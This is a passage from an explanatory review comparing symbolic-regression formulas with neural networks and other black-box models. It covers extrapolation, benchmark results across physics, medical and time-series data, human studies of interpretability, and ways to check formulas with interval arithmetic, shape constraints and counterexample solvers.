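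More data helps a network put the bends in the right places. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve ReLU units on x². The error fell from 0.399 with 5 data points to 0.052 with 150, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The number of pieces needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. An error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10 pieces with one input and 100,000 with five.

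A formula of the right form needs only enough data to estimate its constants. Fitting k constants to n points adds roughly k/n times the noise variance to the average squared error, so fitting two constants to 100 points adds about 2% of that variance. But the search has to find the right form first, and that can take far more data.

### Two cases of extrapolation

Far enough outside its training data, a ReLU network follows a straight line in every direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this behaviour begins almost immediately. Beyond the training range, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in their networks' predictions along each direction away from the origin. They also proved that the slope approaches a constant for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets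 with Hadamard Product* (2022) gives a similar theorem for deeper networks.

Suppose a ReLU network has learned the running example almost perfectly between 0 and 4. At x = 4 the curve has a value of 3.33 and a slope of 1 − 2/36 = 0.944. Continuing at that slope gives

3.33 + 16 × 0.944 = 18.4

at x = 20, where the true value is 19.1. Little is lost, because the true curve is itself close to a straight line there. Even at much larger x, the error stays below 6%.

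The same network does badly in the other direction. The slope at x = 0 is 0.5, so the line reaches −0.95 at x = −1.9, where the true value is 17.1.

For sin(3x + 2), the line fails on both sides. At x = 4 the value is 0.99 and the slope is 0.41, so the line reaches 7.6 at x = 20. The true value there is −0.74, and a sine never exceeds 1. The prediction also depends heavily on where the data stop. If they had ended at x = 3.5, where the slope is almost 3, the line would have reached 49 at x = 20.

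Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalizes outside its data only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This standard is too strict for many practical purposes. The line for the running example fails it at x = 20, but an engineer who can tolerate a 4% error would accept the line.

A network's activation function affects which functions it can extrapolate. In tests by Xu and colleagues, networks with tanh activations extrapolated tanh well but not other functions. Two-layer networks with quadratic activations extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not. Choosing an activation function is therefore much like choosing the primitives for a symbolic search.

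A formula with the right primitives can predict much better outside the training range. *UniSymNet* (2025) compares two symbolic methods with two standard black-box models, an ordinary neural network and a support vector regressor, on test ranges twice as long as the training range. All four fitted the training data for x^(2/3) and x³ + x² + x well, but the symbolic methods were more accurate outside it. Both targets have short exact formulas, which favoured the symbolic methods.

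A formula with the right form still needs accurate constants. If the true formula were sin(3x + 2), a search that returned sin(3.01x + 2) would be off by only 0.15 at x = 20 but half a cycle out of step near x = 314.

### Wrong formulas can fail worse

The degree-four polynomial that passes through the running example at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 stays within 0.005 of the true curve over that range. At x = 20, the polynomial gives 254, while the ReLU line, which fits no better within the data range, is off by 0.7.

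A formula with a pole, a point where it divides by zero, can fail just as badly. Chen, Vinsen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPySR*, fitted a formula to the body measurements of 252 people. It predicts body fat, in per cent, as

A − 43.49 − 543.39·S/(W − 515.23),

where A is the abdomen's circumference in centimetres, W is weight in pounds, and S is two sine terms minus the wrist's circumference. For someone of 180 pounds the result is sensible. For someone of 500 pounds, which is rare but possible, it is hundreds of per cent below zero.

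*Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (Ramlan and Kronberger, 2025) describes extreme predictions of this kind as a common problem in genetic programming. Random forests are safer in this respect because their predictions become constant outside the data. A forest trained on the running example between 0 and 4 would predict about 3.3 at x = 20, which is badly wrong, but its predictions can't grow without limit.

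Ramlan and Kronberger tried to give formulas some of this stability. They used networks, forests and other formulas to predict outputs for artificial points where data were sparse, then repeated the symbolic search with those points included. Across six datasets, this reduced the formulas' error in sparse regions more often than it increased it. But these regions were close to the rest of the data, so the test was much easier than extrapolating from x = 4 to x = 20.

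### The heavy-ion study

The clearest recent comparison on a physics problem is *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* by Cox, Grundler and Li (2026). They wanted a fast substitute for a slow simulation of collisions between gold nuclei. Its two adjustable inputs are X, which sets how much the surrounding matter changes the chance that two particles in the nuclei collide, and K, the stiffness of nuclear matter. Its outputs are two measures of how protons stream out of the collision.

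For seven beam energies, with 120 simulations each, PySR and a neural network both reached an average R² above 0.98 on held-out simulations. At 600 MeV per nucleon, the formula for one of the outputs is

F₁ = X(0.757 − 0.163X) − 25.937/K.

On another 90 simulations, the network averaged 0.97, while five runs of PySR ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. The formulas did not need much data, since holding out half of the simulations instead of a quarter lowered their R² by only about 0.01.

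Working backwards from the outputs to K was harder, and the network was consistently better at it than the formulas. Cox and colleagues had limited the search to ratios of polynomials, which can't easily reproduce the ripples in some of the network's surfaces. They also rejected some formulas with lower errors because these had poles inside the range of the data.

The network trained faster than PySR but made predictions more slowly than the formulas. At the lowest beam energy, training took 0.1 seconds for the network and 61 for PySR, while a million predictions took the network 295 seconds and the formulas 6. One PySR run therefore saves time overall after about 210,000 predictions. Cox and colleagues chose their formulas from 25 runs, which raises that number to about 5 million. These figures depend on the software, since the million predictions took 23 to 28 seconds when the researchers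 ran stored formulas outside PySR.

### Chaotic time series

*Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (Panja, Younes and Chakraborty, 2026) uses formulas to predict the next value of a series from the last few. The tests covered 132 simulated chaotic systems, with 1,000 values for training and 200 for testing. A method based on PySR had the lowest median errors and did significantly better than all the tree ensembles and neural networks. The simulations have 100 points per cycle, which probably helps, because the next value is then close to a smooth continuation of the previous ones.

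On real data, the best formula networks were only slightly more accurate than the best black-box models. For weekly dengue cases in San Juan, the best formula network had a root-mean-square error of 20.7 cases, compared with 21.4 for the best black-box model, a simple network called NLinear, and 25.5 for a random forest. For sea-surface temperatures in the Pacific, the errors were 0.26 °C for the best formula network and 0.28 °C for the best boosted trees. Each test covered only 52 weeks, and a different formula network was best on each series. The one that was best for dengue had an error of 0.44 °C on the temperatures, worse than every tree method.

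PySR's temperature formula was 0.985 times last week's value plus 0.417. It predicts almost no change from week to week, with a slight pull towards 27.8 °C. Its error was 0.27 °C. Panja and colleagues report no result for simply repeating last week's temperature, so it is unclear how much any of the models improved on that. They also tested only one-step-ahead forecasts. Errors in a chaotic system grow quickly over many steps, so the ranking could change for longer forecasts.

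### Medical, school and wine data

Chen and colleagues compared DeepPySR, an extension of PySR that drops unhelpful variables during the search, with tree ensembles and an ordinary neural network. The table gives R² for numerical outputs and F1 for diagnoses. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

| Dataset | Rows | Measure | Best formula | Best black-box model |
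|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 252 | R² | 0.794 | 0.671 (random forest) |
| Heart disease | 303 | F1 | 0.898 | 0.805 (tree ensemble) |
| Maths grades | 395 | R² | 0.964 | 0.865 (random forest) |
| Portuguese grades | 649 | R² | 0.924 | 0.836 (random forest) |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | R² | 0.412 | 0.405 (random forest) |
| White wine quality | 4,898 | R² | 0.349 | 0.457 (neural network) |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | F1 | 0.350 | 0.401 (boosted trees) |

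The formulas did best on the small datasets and lost on the two largest in the table. This is consistent with flexible models needing more data, but seven datasets are too few to establish it. DeepPySR also led on a stroke dataset, whose size the paper gives as both 5,110 and 43,400 rows. The comparisons on the smaller datasets are uncertain too, because those datasets have so few rows. On body fat, for example, the lead over the random forest was not statistically significant.

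DeepPySR took 70 to 150 hours of processor time per dataset because Chen and colleagues tried 27 settings with five-fold cross-validation. That much computation is worthwhile for a formula that doctors will use for years, but not for a quick forecast.

### The newest black-box models

None of these three studies includes a tabular foundation model, which may now be the strongest rival. Such a model is a large network trained on huge numbers of tables, usually synthetic. It takes a new dataset as input and predicts the missing outputs without further training. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), these models now often outperform boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one called TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether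 borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose.

RASR, the pre-trained symbolic model described earlier, uses a tabular foundation model's generator for its synthetic inputs, but Otte and colleagues compare its accuracy only with that of other symbolic methods. A formula that beats boosted trees on a small table may therefore still be less accurate than the best available black-box model.

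### Noise

Networks and symbolic searches can both overfit noisy outputs. Aldeia and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark that separately tested noise, extrapolation and the choice of relevant inputs. In that benchmark, symbolic regression shared many of the weaknesses of ordinary machine learning, though users could offset some with knowledge of the subject.

Formulas can also be sensitive to tiny errors in the inputs. The body-fat formula contains the term sin(738.74·N + sin(0.39·W)), where N is neck circumference in centimetres. A change of 0.0085 cm in N, far too small to detect with a tape measure, takes this sine through a full cycle. For a person of 180 pounds, that moves the prediction up and down by 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the prediction with slightly altered inputs would reveal this problem in any model, readable or not.

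### Does readability cost accuracy?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability where there is none. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared the columns carefully. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts.

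She gives two reasons to expect this. First, if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Second, people can spot mistakes in a readable model, correct the data or the columns, and train again, which can raise accuracy over the course of a project.

The heavy-ion formulas for the two proton flows support her view, as do the results on heart disease and school grades. Chen and colleagues' most demanding test, predicting body mass index from up to 125 variables recorded in childhood, also supports it. Their readable formula uses seven variables, yet it predicted better than every tree ensemble and the ordinary network at all six ages from 10 to 27. At age 8, the random forest did better (R² of 0.765 against 0.674 for the formula).

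In tests on structured data, black-box models also did better than formulas on white wine, on diabetes and at inferring the stiffness K. Chen and colleagues' readable formulas scored lower than their most accurate ones on most datasets. On red wine, for example, R² fell from 0.412 to 0.363. "Readable" there mostly means short, so the body-fat formula counts as readable even though it includes the sine of the neck measurement. If tabular foundation models keep improving, choosing a formula will mean giving up more accuracy, even on tables where Rudin's argument used to hold.

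Requiring a readable formula clearly reduces accuracy on images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network had the right label among its top five guesses for about 85% of the pictures, compared with 74% for the best entry that relied on hand-designed features. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each operator takes two inputs, a formula with 30 symbols can use at most 15 of those numbers, and a slight shift of the camera would change which parts of the scene they describe. Language poses a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and nobody has found a readable formula that translates a paragraph.

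Rudin replies that image networks can also be made more transparent, for example by having them compare parts of a picture with stored examples. That may help people check a decision, but it doesn't turn the network into a formula.

How the information is spread across the columns matters more than the number of columns. In the body-mass data, a few columns carried most of the signal, so a short formula could ignore the rest. In an image, almost no single pixel matters, and the useful patterns involve thousands of pixels.

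Training a black-box model on the same data is useful even for someone who wants a formula, because the comparison can show how much the formula misses. Chen and colleagues attribute their formula's low score on the white wine data partly to noisy ratings. But the black-box neural network explained 46% of the variation in the same ratings and the formula only 35%, so noise can't account for the difference.

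## Reading a formula: what people can and cannot learn from it

Choosing a formula over a more accurate black-box network makes sense only if people can do something useful with the formula that they can't do with the network. "Readable" can refer to several things people can do with a formula, and a given formula may allow only some of them.

### What it can mean to understand a formula

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes meanings of "interpretability" that researchers had conflated. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every step of the calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. In the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), the calculation at x = 3 is 12 divided by 5, or 2.4. Lipton notes that no type of model guarantees simulatability, since a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a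 compact neural network. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts current methods by Lipton's categories, symbolic regression aims for simulatability when it searches for short expressions.

Decomposability means that each input, constant and intermediate result has an intuitive meaning. The running example has no such meaning as pure algebra, but it gains one if x is the number of successes in an experiment that has never failed. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the chance of another success as (x + 1)/(x + 2). Since y equals x times that fraction, y is the expected number of successes in the next x trials.

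This reading also connects the formula to a mechanism, because Laplace's rule follows from the assumption that all success rates were equally likely beforehand, which people can state and dispute. They could not infer this derivation from the symbols alone. Someone who found the same formula in friction data would need a different derivation, or might never find one.

Predicting the effect of a change requires no story, only the slope, which is 1 − 2/(x + 2)². From the slope and the formula, a reader can work out the following:

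- When x is large, the slope is close to 1, so raising x by one raises y by about one.
- The slope is zero at x ≈ −0.59 and x ≈ −3.41. Between those points, y falls as x rises, except at the break at x = −2, where it jumps from far below zero to far above.
- No value of x gives a y between −5.83 and −0.17.

Someone who could only feed numbers into a black-box model would need many trials to suspect the last fact and could not be sure of it. However, the slope reliably predicts how y changes only when the change in x is small. At x = −1.9 the slope is −199, so moving x 0.05 closer to the break would raise y by about 10 if the slope stayed constant, but y actually rises by 20.

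A slope also shows how the formula's output changes with an input, which may differ from what would happen if someone changed that input in reality. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put them in danger. The sign of a slope can also depend on the other inputs. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

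Lipton also applies "transparency" to training methods. Training a linear regression provably reaches a single best solution, but OccamNet and the other samplers come with no such proof.

### A survey of what people find readable

Most symbolic regression programs use a formula's size as a stand-in for its readability. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could read formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions asked for an output, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. Others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is defined everywhere in an interval.

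The survey drew 334 respondents, who each answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score out of 100, then fitted this rule to it:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the size of the formula, n is the number of operations, m is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sines and roots), and c counts how often one of those acts directly on another. Applying the rule to a few formulas shows how little size matters by comparison:

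| Formula | Size | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| (x·x + x)/(x + 2) | 9 | 75.3 |
| sin(3x + 2) | 6 | 73.0 |
| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 66.2 |
| Any formula with 14 additions or multiplications | 29 | 66.3 |

By this rule, a cosine inside a sine is about as hard to read as a line of arithmetic as wide as the page. This gives some support to the ban on nested trigonometric functions in deep symbolic regression. It also suggests that the body-fat formula from the previous section, which has a sine inside a sine, is harder to read than its length implies.

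The rule captures a tendency but can't reliably rank two particular formulas. It explains about half of the variation in the scores, and its average error of 26% is larger than the differences in the table. Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to only 73 data points because they had to pool answers about similar formulas. They recruited respondents from universities, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit, so many were probably comfortable with algebra. Because the variables had no meaning, the survey could not measure whether people connect a formula to a mechanism.

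Virgolin and colleagues then ran genetic programming on 13 datasets, using the predicted score instead of size to measure simplicity. The most accurate formulas were often longer than those found using size but had fewer sines and exponentials, and on most datasets they predicted new data better. Virgolin and colleagues judged these formulas at least as readable, but did not show them to a new group of people.

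### Whether seeing the model helps

Being able to work out a formula's output is different from making better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the coefficients and half saw only the predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

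In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had followed their model exactly.

The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price.

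| Experiment | People | Change in the design | Were people who saw the coefficients worse at correcting large errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes, on the most unusual apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes, on the most unusual apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

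Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment's odd layout. Simulating the model may also have anchored people to its inflated price. The last two experiments fit this account but don't prove it. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices, which also suggests they had too much information.

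These results come from members of the public using a linear model for one task, and an engineer studying a formula at leisure is in a different position. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were in the engineer's position when they constructed apartments that the model would misprice. They could do this because they had read its coefficients and seen how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Finding such weak points would have been harder with a black box. A formula may therefore help people more when they are looking for its errors than when they are using it case after case. For routine use, the experiments suggest asking people for their own estimate first and warning them about unusual inputs.

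There is still little direct evidence on equations. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), a newer human study, used solutions to combinatorial problems, where the task is to find the best of many arrangements. Its exploratory experiment, with 73 people and 1,664 judgements, found a significant link between a solution's complexity and people's preferences about interpretability. Preferences are weaker evidence than correct answers because people may like a solution they misunderstand.

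### Explaining formulas that are too long to read

Many formulas are too long to follow. In tests on 100 equations from the Feynman lectures, *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* found a median size of 50 for Operon's formulas and 100 for those of ITEA, another evolutionary method. The two were the most accurate of ten regression methods, ahead of neural networks and boosted trees. Together they recovered the exact equation in about 42% of cases.

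For the rest, a user can use explanation methods, which estimate how much each input matters. The benchmark compared eight of these methods and random guessing. One method, called partial effects, uses the slope with respect to each input. For Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², the slope with respect to distance is −2F/r, so increasing the distance by 1% weakens the force by about 2%. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs.

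The true equations were known, so the benchmark could apply each explanation method to both the true equation and the fitted model and compare the results. It also measured how much an explanation changed when the inputs moved slightly. Partial effects and SHAP were the most robust overall. Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path between two inputs, was unstable only for models built from decision trees. This makes sense because a tree's predictions change in jumps and have a slope of zero everywhere else.

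A formula of size 50 can therefore be useful to someone who can't read it, since a computer can calculate its exact slopes. But a good explanation doesn't show that the formula is right. Between x = 20 and x = 30, the slope of the running example stays between 0.995 and 0.999, while the wrong formula x − 0.925 has a slope of 1, so the two explanations would be almost identical. The benchmark also involved no human readers, so it can't show whether the explanations help anyone.

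### The dispute over short formulas

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object to calling a formula interpretable because it is short. All 16 works on discovering equations in their table treat shortness as at least part of interpretability. Eight also mention how easily a reader can see the model's behaviour, and only two mention physical mechanisms.

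They ask the reader to imagine a search that relates the force F on the end of a beam to its displacement u and returns

u = aF − bF², with a and b positive.

An engineer recognizes the first term of the beam formula as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way. If F were instead hours of study and u a test score, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what the terms stand for. The engineer understood the beam formula only because they already knew the mechanisms, so the search taught them little.

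Another imagined search returns an equation for how a dissolved substance spreads. Three of its terms describe flow, diffusion and chemical reaction. The fourth, the concentration multiplied by the size of its gradient, is short but has no known meaning. Rowan and Doostan object to dismissing it as unphysical, because a rule of accepting only familiar terms would exclude discoveries. The same problem affects the choice of primitives. If a user supplies only terms with known mechanisms, the resulting equation will make sense but can't contain a new mechanism.

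Researchers in symbolic regression like to cite Kepler as a model. His laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but he could not explain why they held. Newton explained them about 70 years later by deriving them from his mechanics and the law of gravity.

Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in a measured part of a theory that people can derive. A formula for the energy stored in a stretched material would meet the second condition, however long it is.

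This definition has odd consequences, some of which its proponents accept openly. The basic principles do not count as interpretable, because they cannot be derived from anything deeper. A large neural network that predicts stored energy does count, because physicists know what the output means, even though they could not follow the calculation or see how a change in the input affects the output. The definition captures the connection to mechanisms but leaves out the other abilities people usually want from a readable model. It also suits only some users. A bank's auditor needs to trace how a loan formula reached its result, whether or not a law of nature lies behind it.

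People who defend short formulas mostly do so because they are easier to trace. Makke and Chawla, for example, call a model interpretable if a person can succinctly trace how its inputs lead to its output. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) argues that people can understand short combinations of familiar operations but lose track when there are many. On this view, a formula must be short for people to follow it, but shortness alone is not enough to explain it. Shortening a formula doesn't have to make it less accurate. Aldeia reports that a method for removing redundant parts during the search produced formulas that were both simpler and more accurate.

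Rowan and Doostan concede that a short formula has scientific value even when nobody understands it yet. A derivation from physical principles might one day produce a short equation, but is very unlikely to produce a neural network. Kepler's laws helped confirm Newton's theory because they were simple enough to derive from it. Rowan and Doostan doubt that this benefit extends to formulas that only summarize measurements, such as a formula for how a particular material stretches.

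Both sides accept that a short formula is easier to follow and that following it doesn't explain why it holds. They disagree only about whether "interpretable" should mean that people can follow a formula or that they can explain why it holds, so a paper that uses the word should specify which it has tested.

### Readable rules over pixels and hidden features

Dugan and colleagues also tried OccamNet on images, where a formula can be easy to calculate and still hard to understand. Their first task was to tell handwritten 0s from 7s in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a value from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). One of the formulas OccamNet found has an output for each digit:

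y₀ = tanh(10·(max(x₂₅,₁₅, x₂₆,₁₉) + tanh(x₁₅,₁₅) + 2x₂₅,₁₀ + 2x₂₅,₁₃))

y₁ = tanh(10·tanh(10·(x₁₈,₈ + x₂₀,₆))).

An output counts as "yes" if it is above 0.5. For y₁, this happens once the two pixels add up to about 0.006, so y₁ in effect detects any ink in either of two places. y₀ detects a trace of ink in any of five places. The tanh inside another tanh only turns a sum into a yes-or-no answer here, although the survey would lead one to expect trouble with such nesting. The formula does not use the other 777 pixels, and a reader can easily predict that a small smudge on one of the right pixels is enough to fool it.

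The meaning of the pixels is less clear. Dugan and colleagues describe the two pixels in y₁ as signs of a 7, which is plausible if the first number counts columns, because both pixels are then at the upper right, where a 7 has its corner. If the first number counts rows, they are at the lower left, where a 0 usually has ink and a 7 doesn't. The other output fits the second reading better, because it includes a pixel near the centre, where a 0 is hollow, and several near the bottom, where the stem of a 7 ends. Although the formula gives every step of the calculation, a reader needs the numbering convention and some sample images to know what it detects.

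OccamNet's best accuracy in ten trials was 92.9%, against 92.8% for HeuristicLab, another symbolic regression program. When the task was to tell three digits apart, OccamNet reached 59.6% and HeuristicLab 81.2%. HeuristicLab also searches for formulas, so OccamNet's low score reflects the limits of its search more than the limits of formulas.

In another test, Dugan and colleagues first passed photographs of minivans and porcupines through ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. It converts each picture into a list of numbers called features, which OccamNet took as its inputs. When they trained OccamNet by gradient descent and left the ResNet unchanged, it reached 98.1%, compared with 97.7% for an ordinary network with as many weights as OccamNet. Its entire formula was

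y₀ = x₁₈₃₈ and y₁ = x₁₅₅₇.

The program picks whichever class has the larger output. This rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't show what feature 1838 responds to, which might be wheels, metal, or the roads in photos of minivans. The ResNet does almost all of the recognition, and it is as opaque as before. Models of this kind don't meet Lipton's criterion of decomposability, which requires inputs that people can interpret. In a further test, training adjusted the ResNet together with OccamNet, so what a feature responds to could change while the rule stayed the same.

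One response is to train the hidden features to resemble quantities that people already use. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) describes a network that learns variables from recordings of moving systems, such as pendulums. The network's variables correlate more strongly with the standard ones than those of an earlier method do. PySR then found formulas for the learned variables using only sines, addition, subtraction and multiplication. This works for a pendulum because physicists already describe it by its angle and speed. The recordings also included a lava lamp and a flame, which have no agreed short list of variables that a formula could use.

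## Checking a formula: bounds, limits and proofs

People can check how a formula behaves even if they can't say what its terms mean. Some checks take a minute by hand, and others cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody has measured. The table lists them roughly in order of effort, with the results for the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2).

| Check | What to do | Running example |
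|---|---|---|
| Units | Compare the units of terms joined by a plus or minus sign | x² + x makes sense only if x is a pure number |
| Special values and limits | Try zero and very large inputs | 0 at x = 0, and close to x − 1 when x is large |
| Symmetry | Swap inputs or reverse their signs | A half-turn around the point (−2, −3) leaves the curve unchanged |
| Poles and undefined regions | Look for zero denominators, and for roots or logarithms of negative numbers | Undefined at x = −2 |
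| Monotonicity | Find the sign of the slope | Increasing from x = 0 to x = 10 |
| Bounds | Find the lowest and highest values over a whole range | 0 to 9.17 for x between 0 and 10 |
| Agreement with theory | Derive the formula from accepted principles | Follows from Laplace's rule if x counts successes in an experiment that has never failed |

The simple checks alone catch many bad formulas. E2E's formula for the force on a charge in an electric field fails the test at zero field because of its stray term 0.014q. It also fails a symmetry test, because reversing the field should reverse the force, but that term doesn't change sign. The tanh formula for Kepler's law fails at very large distances, and the body-fat formula has a pole that is visible from its denominator.

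Monotonicity and bounds are harder to check because they are claims about infinitely many inputs.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For the running example with x between 0 and 10, it goes as follows:

1. x² lies between 0 and 100, so x² + x lies between 0 and 110.
2. x + 2 lies between 2 and 12.
3. The quotient therefore lies between 0/12 = 0 and 110/2 = 55.

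Writing the same function as x − 1 + 2/(x + 2) gives different bounds. Here x − 1 lies between −1 and 9, and 2/(x + 2) lies between 1/6 and 1, so the sum lies between −0.83 and 10.

The true range is 0 to 9.17. Both results are valid because they contain every value the function takes, but they are too wide because the method treats each appearance of x as a separate variable. To reach 55, x would have to be 10 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator at the same time. For the same reason, the method gives x − x a range of −10 to 10 instead of 0.

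Both results are valid, so the function's values must lie where they overlap, between 0 and 10. Splitting the input range also tightens the bounds. Applying the first form to each half separately lowers the upper bound from 55 to 15.7, and using ten pieces lowers it to 10.

The slope, 1 − 2/(x + 2)², contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range, 0.5 to 0.99. This range is positive, which proves that the function increases between 0 and 10. Its lowest and highest values are therefore at the ends, and calculating them gives the function's exact range, 0 to 9.17.

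The way the slope is written matters just as much. The quotient rule gives

((2x + 1)(x + 2) − (x² + x))/(x + 2)²,

and without simplification its interval is −27 to 63. A program that used this form couldn't tell that the function is increasing.

Interval arithmetic also detects possible poles. For x between −3 and 0, the denominator x + 2 lies between −1 and 2. That interval contains zero, so the program flags the division. Some of these warnings are false alarms. For x between 0 and 1, the denominator of 1/(x² − x + 1) is never below 0.75, but its calculated interval is 0 to 2, so the program flags this division too.

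A formula that passes an interval check is certain to have the property being checked, but one that fails may still have it. Any violation found by testing at sample points is real, but this method can miss violations between the points.

### Enforcing constraints during the search

A user who knows that an output must be positive, or must rise with a certain input, can build this constraint into the search. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) does this with genetic programming. For each candidate formula, the program derives the slopes, calculates intervals for the output and the slopes, and compares these intervals with the user's constraints. A candidate that violates a constraint gets the worst possible fitness. Another version keeps the failing formulas in a separate population, where selection favours those closest to meeting the constraints.

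The method was tested on 19 known formulas, each with and without noise, and on four sets of real measurements. The final formulas were then checked at a million random points. Searches with constraints found acceptable formulas most of the time, while no method produced them in every run without constraints.

One real dataset contained measurements of static friction between plates. Engineers expected friction to fall as pressure and temperature rose. Many of the unconstrained formulas had poles at temperatures near zero, outside the data, while the constrained ones behaved sensibly there. But for ordinary genetic programming, the constraints raised the typical test error on this dataset from 7.2% to 10.0% of the variance. They also raised that method's error in 27 of the 42 tests overall and made its search about five times slower.

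Correct constraints add information, so Kronberger and colleagues had hoped for lower errors. They suggest that the constraints may slow the search or reduce variety in the population, or that the wide intervals may make the program reject good formulas. The last of these could happen in the running example, where a program that used the unsimplified slope above would give the true formula the worst possible fitness.

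Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, used a gentler approach. Their program measures how far each interval extends past its limit and minimizes both that distance and the error. They also used much more noise, which at its highest level varied as much as the true outputs.

When the methods ran without constraints, between 42% and 94% of their final formulas violated at least one constraint, depending on the method and the noise. Adding the constraints reduced this to below 2% for all methods but one, which reached 12% because it readjusted the constants after the check. Users should therefore repeat the check after the last change to a formula.

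The effect of the constraints on accuracy depended on the noise. The table shows the number of problems on which the best constrained method had a lower, equal or higher error than the best unconstrained one. The extrapolation tests used the outer edges of the input range, which the training data did not cover.

| Noise | Inside the training range (13 problems) | Outside it (16 problems) |
|---|---|---|
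| None | 2 lower, 6 equal, 5 higher | 0 lower, 4 equal, 12 higher |
| 10% | 12 lower, 1 higher | 7 lower, 9 higher |
| 30% | 9 lower, 4 higher | 5 lower, 1 equal, 10 higher |
| 100% | 10 lower, 3 higher | 10 lower, 6 higher |

Constraints seem to help when the data are noisy, but Haider and colleagues compared the best of five constrained methods with the best of three unconstrained ones, which favours the constrained methods. They found no statistically significant difference between the leading methods of each kind. They had expected constraints to help most with extrapolation, but found no convincing evidence of a benefit there. Results varied widely between problems. At 10% noise, constraints cut the extrapolation error of ordinary genetic programming from 79% to 20% on one function and raised it from 39% to 265% on another.

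*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (Haider, 2022) states that constraints lead to better extrapolation, but its experiments compare two constrained searches with each other, so they can't support that claim. The best reason to use constraints is that the resulting formula has the required property. Constraints may not reduce its error.

### Searching for a counterexample

A solver can search for an input that makes a formula break a rule. Suppose y must never be negative for x between 0 and 10. The user asks the solver for an x in that range where y < 0. For the line y = x − 0.925, which fits the running example well between 20 and 30, the solver could return x = 0, where y = −0.925. If a formula has no such x, a solver that is complete for that kind of formula can prove it.

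For the running example, the user could also check whether y ever exceeds x. When x + 2 is positive, y > x means x² + x > x² + 2x, which simplifies to x < 0. No number between 0 and 10 satisfies this, so y never exceeds x in that range. This must hold under the reading based on Laplace's rule, because the expected number of successes can't exceed the number of trials.

Bladek and Krawiec built such a solver into genetic programming in 2019. When the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the training set, so later formulas are also evaluated on it. Their method can also check symmetry, which the interval method of Kronberger and colleagues doesn't support.

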